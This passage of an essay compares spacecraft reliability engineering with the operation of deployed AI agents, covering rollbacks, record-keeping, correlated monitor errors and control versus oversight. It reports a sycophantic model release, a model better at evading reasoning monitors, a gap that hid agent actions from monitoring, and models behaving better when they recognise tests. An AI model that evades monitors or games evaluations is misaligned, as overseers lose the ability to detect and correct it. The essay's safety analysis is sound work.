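A rollback doesn't remove the cause of the problem. If OpenAI had restored the old GPT-4o and then trained the next update with the same mixture of rewards, it could have produced another sycophantic model. The cause was hard to isolate because each change had looked beneficial on its own. Testing every combination of three changes, each included or left out, would mean training and comparing eight models, and ten changes would mean 1,024. Engineers can easily remove a line from a prompt and rerun the tests, but they can't retrain a large model a thousand times.

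Temporary repairs can mislead people too. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude's software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, so they added a workaround. In August 2025, they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. They had fixed one cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault, which then reached customers. Before removing the workaround, they could have recorded every kind of error it was suppressing, though they would have had to suspect there was more than one.

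Nor can a rollback undo what an agent has already done, such as deleting a file or stealing a password.

### What to keep

Before withdrawing a faulty model, the company needs to save enough to study it afterwards:

- the weights, with earlier copies saved during training and a record of the data and rewards used
- the system prompt, tool permissions and monitoring thresholds in force at the time
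- the version and settings of the serving software, and which server handled each request
- a log of what the model received, wrote and did, including its reasoning where available
- everything its tools sent back.

The last item is easy to overlook. If an agent reports a false figure after reading a web page that has since changed, investigators can't tell whether the agent invented the figure or copied it.

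Even with a complete record, engineers may not reproduce the fault on the first attempt, because models generate text partly at random. If a fault appears in 1 per cent of runs, engineers need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Anthropic's third fault was even harder to reproduce, because it could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

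Keeping every record conflicts with privacy. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read customers' conversations, and this slowed its investigation in 2025. A company can reduce the conflict by storing technical details separately from the text of conversations. A list of which server handled each request would have helped Anthropic find the routing fault without revealing what anyone wrote. The saved weights of a dangerous model also need protection, and OpenAI now encrypts the copies it saves of Astra and similar models.

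### Whether a second model is a real check

OpenAI estimates that monitoring models with other models takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models. As with the students' 27 programs, the benefit depends on how often the monitor and the model it monitors fail together.

Suppose engineers plant 1,000 faults in some code. The model that wrote the code misses 200 of them when it checks its own work, and a second model misses 100. If their misses were independent, about 20 faults would get past both models. If 80 actually do, the second model catches only 60 per cent of the 200 faults the first one missed, although it catches 90 per cent of all the faults. A company that looked only at the 90 per cent figure would expect about 20 faults to get past both models instead of 80.

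Research suggests that shared errors between models are a serious problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question has four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so using a competitor's model as the checker helps less than one might hope. The 60 per cent figure does not apply directly to monitoring, because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often a monitor misses an agent's misconduct.

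The evidence from 2026 is more limited. Several human and automated reviews missed the Claude Code bug that cleared old reasoning. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, so a newer model from the same company can catch something an older one misses. But this was a single bug that the engineers already knew about, and Opus 4.7 found it when it had all the related code to read, which may have mattered as much as the choice of model.

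An agent may also try to avoid being caught, and then its failures and the monitor's are no longer random. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz writes that monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The weakness that METR and Redwood found could have hidden hundreds of actions from monitoring. Adding more monitoring models would not have helped, because none of them would have received the record of those actions.

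A useful second check therefore needs different evidence as well as a different model. OpenAI's first stage of monitoring examines activity inside the model rather than the text it writes. Network equipment can record connections in a log stored on a machine the agents cannot reach, and simple software can block forbidden connections without judging intent. This crude rule will sometimes block legitimate work, but it won't make the mistakes a language model makes.

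## Where the comparison between spacecraft and AI holds and where it fails

Many operating practices work even if engineers do not understand the system they run, while others depend on that understanding. A network block, for example, stops an AI agent from reaching the internet even if nobody knows why it tried. People who disagree about whether AI companies should copy older industries often have different practices in mind.

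### The case for borrowing

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI safety would succeed if it adopted the best practices of other engineering professions. A year later he complained there that almost nobody in the field wanted to write a proper specification, which he pictured as hundreds of pages of required behaviours and error tolerances for different uses. Both posts state a position without arguing for it at length. Steven Byrnes quotes them to disagree with them in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026).

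Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, make a more detailed case. They specialise in showing that critical systems are safe, and describe eight steps that engineers follow for something like an aircraft's flight controls:

1. Describe the environment, including the weather, the sensors and the people involved.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Write safety requirements, with acceptable failure rates.
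5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the evidence into an argument that the system is safe.

AI developers have trouble with steps 6 and 7 because they don't know in detail how a trained model works. Steps 1 to 5 are hard for a general-purpose model because its developer can't know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest working through the steps for some representative uses and surrounding the model with guards, which are simpler components that engineers can verify thoroughly. For example, a nuclear reactor's protection system checks a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, without needing to model everything in the core. OpenAI's new network controls follow the same idea.

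Bloomfield and Rushby also report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification (step 7). The problems arise earlier, when engineers set the wrong requirements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. This supports borrowing the method, but also suggests deciding what to require is harder than checking the result.

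### The case for caution

Byrnes worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He specialised in early designs and doesn't claim to be an expert on reliability. He says engineers on such projects know exactly what a device should do in every situation they care about, and can predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They then test the device to check the prediction. If a part survives a vibration test but moves twice as far as they calculated, they know they have misunderstood it.

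Byrnes doubts that anyone could do this for a future AI that founds and runs companies as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because none existed. Byrnes still thinks that a system that has to work the first time needs at least rigorous engineering. The solar sensor was such a system, and an AI with a chance to seize power irreversibly would be another. He therefore agrees with Achiam that AI needs this rigour, but thinks nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

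One reply to Byrnes pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for how their chatbots should behave. Another proposed specifying only the outcomes to avoid. Byrnes answered that a capable AI that followed a list literally would find loopholes, and one that reliably followed its intent would hardly need the list. This argument is strong for an AI with broad freedom to act, but weaker for operators of today's agents, because some limits, such as a ban on connecting to the internet, leave little room for interpretation. Childers's criteria for a safe satellite are similarly narrow, since they leave out whether the satellite is doing anything useful.

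*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (Raymond Arnold, 2022) looks at organisations instead of designs. After about ten hours of reading about nuclear plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, Arnold's main doubt about the comparison was whether AI researchers get similar feedback. Crews in those fields repeat similar tasks and usually learn of a mistake quickly, while AI researchers try new things and may learn of mistakes more slowly. He thought designing new aircraft might be a closer parallel to AI research than operating them. His doubt applies less to deployed AI, since a company running thousands of agents gets results every hour.

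Arnold expected some habits to transfer, such as tracking failures and auditing current practice. He was less sure about letting the person who knows most make the decision, because the best AI designer may give little thought to security.

The evidence that other industries can learn these habits is thin. Arnold cites a report in which hospitals that adopted them cut serious safety events to zero over nine years, which he found hard to believe. Someone replying to his post argued that hospitals have nearly eliminated a few easily counted errors while making many others. The hospitals' figure also depended on staff reporting events, so it has the same weakness as a count of pilots' reports. In a follow-up, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), Arnold distinguishes an organisation that people generally trust from one with the specific skills that dangerous work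 requires.

### Six differences

A comparison can be useful even where it fails, because learning why a policy won't transfer is itself a lesson. Hatz (2025) makes this point in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Six differences between spacecraft and AI matter most for the practices described so far.

Acceptance tests and alarms work less well for AI agents because there is no complete specification of what an agent should do. An alarm can go off when a reaction wheel leaves its permitted range of speeds, but an agent writing a program has no such range, so a monitor has to judge whether its actions look suspicious. Operators can still set firm limits on which files, networks and accounts the agent may use.

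**Poor understanding of internal causes.** Anomaly reporting is the practice most affected, because reviewers may have to close a report without knowing the cause. Voyager 1's engineers traced lost data to a small part of one computer's memory. AI engineers can often trace a fault in the serving software, but seldom a habit the model picked up in training. On JPL's scale, a habit with a significant effect and no known cause would probably get a Red Flag. Even if retraining makes the behaviour disappear from tests, the cause may remain.

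**Behaviour that may change under test.** Unlike a satellite operator, which tests on a ground copy, an AI company can test the actual model. But it can't reproduce everything customers will do with the model. Byrnes compares this to a car that is 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry track and fails in cold rain. The track results are accurate, but they don't predict how the car will perform in the rain unless somebody understands how it grips the road. AI systems may also evade oversight, for example by behaving better when they recognise a test, which makes good results harder to trust.

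**Many copies of an AI can run at once, at machine speed**, which weakens redundancy and human review. One serious error per million hours would be excellent for a single machine, but 100,000 copies running at once would produce one every ten hours on average. A reply to Byrnes suggests that well-behaved copies could watch the rest. That would help if the copies failed independently, but they share the same weights, and even models from different companies share many errors.

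**Frequent releases.** A satellite's operators can spend twenty years learning how it behaves, but an AI model may be replaced within months. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (2026), a forum post, proposes giving outside evaluators at least sixty business days, or twelve weeks, and making each advance depend on passing a set of tests. If a company released a model every six weeks, two more would be out by the time the evaluators finished. The post also cites Anthropic's admission that engineers short of time used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate it. The proposal is sensible, but the post exaggerates NASA's discipline in claiming that the agency never redefined a milestone because of the schedule. NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before testing the lunar module with a crew, partly because the module was late.

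**Competitive pressure** weakens the right to stop, but it is the least unusual of the six. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lessons of past disasters apply to AI too, and that rushing contributed to many of those disasters. One of its examples is the submarine USS Scorpion. During the Cold War, the US Navy left safety-critical work out of the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner. It later sank, though experts still dispute the cause. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that AI companies can stop some work despite the competition, but the companies chose the terms themselves.

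Large websites also face frequent releases and competition. Kroll and colleagues describe how some of them manage through site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that allowance, engineers can delay new features. Managers can still overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. This works partly because an outage hurts the company itself. When the harm falls on outsiders, an internal allowance may need a regulator to enforce it.

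### Which practices need a theory of the system

| Practice | What it needs | Main difficulty with deployed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right to stop | A trigger and a person with authority | Stopping costs money and may come too late |
| Protected reporting | Safety from punishment for the reporter | Staff see little of what agents do |
| Recorded dissent | A written objection kept with the decision | Managers can ignore it |
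| Change log | A dated record of every change | It must include prompts, tools and monitors |
| Fault tree | Known causes and their probabilities | Nobody can show that the list of causes is complete |
| Validated simulator | Evidence that it matches real use | Customers' uses vary too widely |
| Numerical failure rate | A stable system and representative tests | Both the model and its uses keep changing |

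Engineers can follow the first four practices without knowing how the model works or what caused its behaviour. For example, they can still stop an agent, report a worry or record a change. Bloomfield and Rushby treat configuration management as a minimum for trusting any system, because evidence is of little use if nobody knows which version of the system it describes.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For a satellite that needs three of its four reaction wheels, losing any two means losing control, and engineers can estimate how likely that is. They could also draw a tree for an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, with branches for a misread instruction or a malicious web page. But they couldn't show that they had found every branch, and any probabilities would be guesses. The method works better for the ordinary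 software around the model, such as the permissions that should have blocked the deletion.

Failure rates are even harder to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as the kind of rate needed for extreme risks. To be 95 per cent confident of that rate from testing alone, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running 100,000 copies would cut this to about three and a half years, but the model would have to stay unchanged throughout, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Aircraft makers avoid this problem by relying on knowledge of how the system works as well as on tests. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that, without such knowledge, testing an AI model from the outside gives very low confidence.

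### When a reviewer can still change the outcome

A person can be involved without being able to prevent anything. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control operates before or during an action to prevent failures. Oversight either sets policy or reviews what has happened, so that people can detect failures, repair the damage or do better next time. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control, as when an alert to staff (oversight) leads to a command that stops the agent (control).

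When spacecraft designers decide what to leave to the ground, they compare how quickly people can respond with how quickly the harm would be done. The same comparison applies to AI, where a reviewer can change the outcome if people can respond in time. OpenAI's new paging system could take up to an hour to go from alert to pause, and an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that time. The system could interrupt an attack that lasts for days, like the one on Hugging Face, but not the deletion of a database, which may take a single action.

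Controls on fast actions have to be in place beforehand. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too quickly for anyone to supervise, so engineers build in its limits. An AI company can similarly allow an agent to read files but not delete them, or require approval before it spends money.

Requiring approval gives a person time to consider a request, but the person also has to understand it. Manheim and Homewood note that even the developers of a complex program often can't foresee the effects of a change to its code. A reviewer who approves an agent's code line by line may therefore contribute less than a good set of automated tests. In other systems, a person approves a decision that the software has effectively already made, which gives only the appearance of supervision.

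A late review can still change the outcome if someone can undo the harm, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. Where no better measure exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the share of activity that the review covers by the share of failures it detects and the share of those that people put right. If these are 90, 80 and 50 per cent, the review corrects 36 per cent of failures. A company that advertised only the 90 per cent would greatly overstate how well its review works.

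### When a procedure becomes a ritual

Borrowed procedures can become paperwork that protects nobody. Manheim and Homewood cite a warning by the legal scholar Riikka Koulu that human oversight of algorithms could become an "empty procedural shell". Kroll and colleagues describe symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the appearance of safety but carries on as before. If managers trust such a procedure, it can be worse than having none.

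The older industries have the same problem. The reply to Arnold that criticised hospitals also dismissed nearly all nuclear safety measures as symbolic and motivated by paranoia. The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse is a good reason to reject the charge of paranoia. But the plant was inspected and regulated at the time, so the case also shows that a full set of procedures can miss a serious danger.

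Evidence can partly settle whether a procedure is a ritual. One sign is that reviews never change anything. JPL's independent reviewers, by contrast, changed many of the contractors' risk ratings on one mission. If an AI company's reviewers approved hundreds of changes in a year without delaying any or adding a condition, the submissions might all have been excellent, but more likely the reviewers weren't looking hard. Approvals dated after the launch would be even stronger evidence that the reviews were a ritual.

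The most direct way to test an approval step is to slip, say, 50 disguised dangerous requests into the thousands that a company's staff approve for agents. If the staff caught 45, the step would be useful, but if they caught five, it would be close to a formality, however carefully they filled in the forms.

Dissent is harder to test this way. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when others saw the role as a formality. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. An investigator could check what happened to past objections and whether the people who raised them were still invited to meetings a year later.

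A procedure that people rarely use can still serve a purpose. A company may go for months without needing to shut down all its agents, but it needs a timed drill to find out whether it could. A drill in June 2026 might have shown OpenAI that its list of running models was incomplete.
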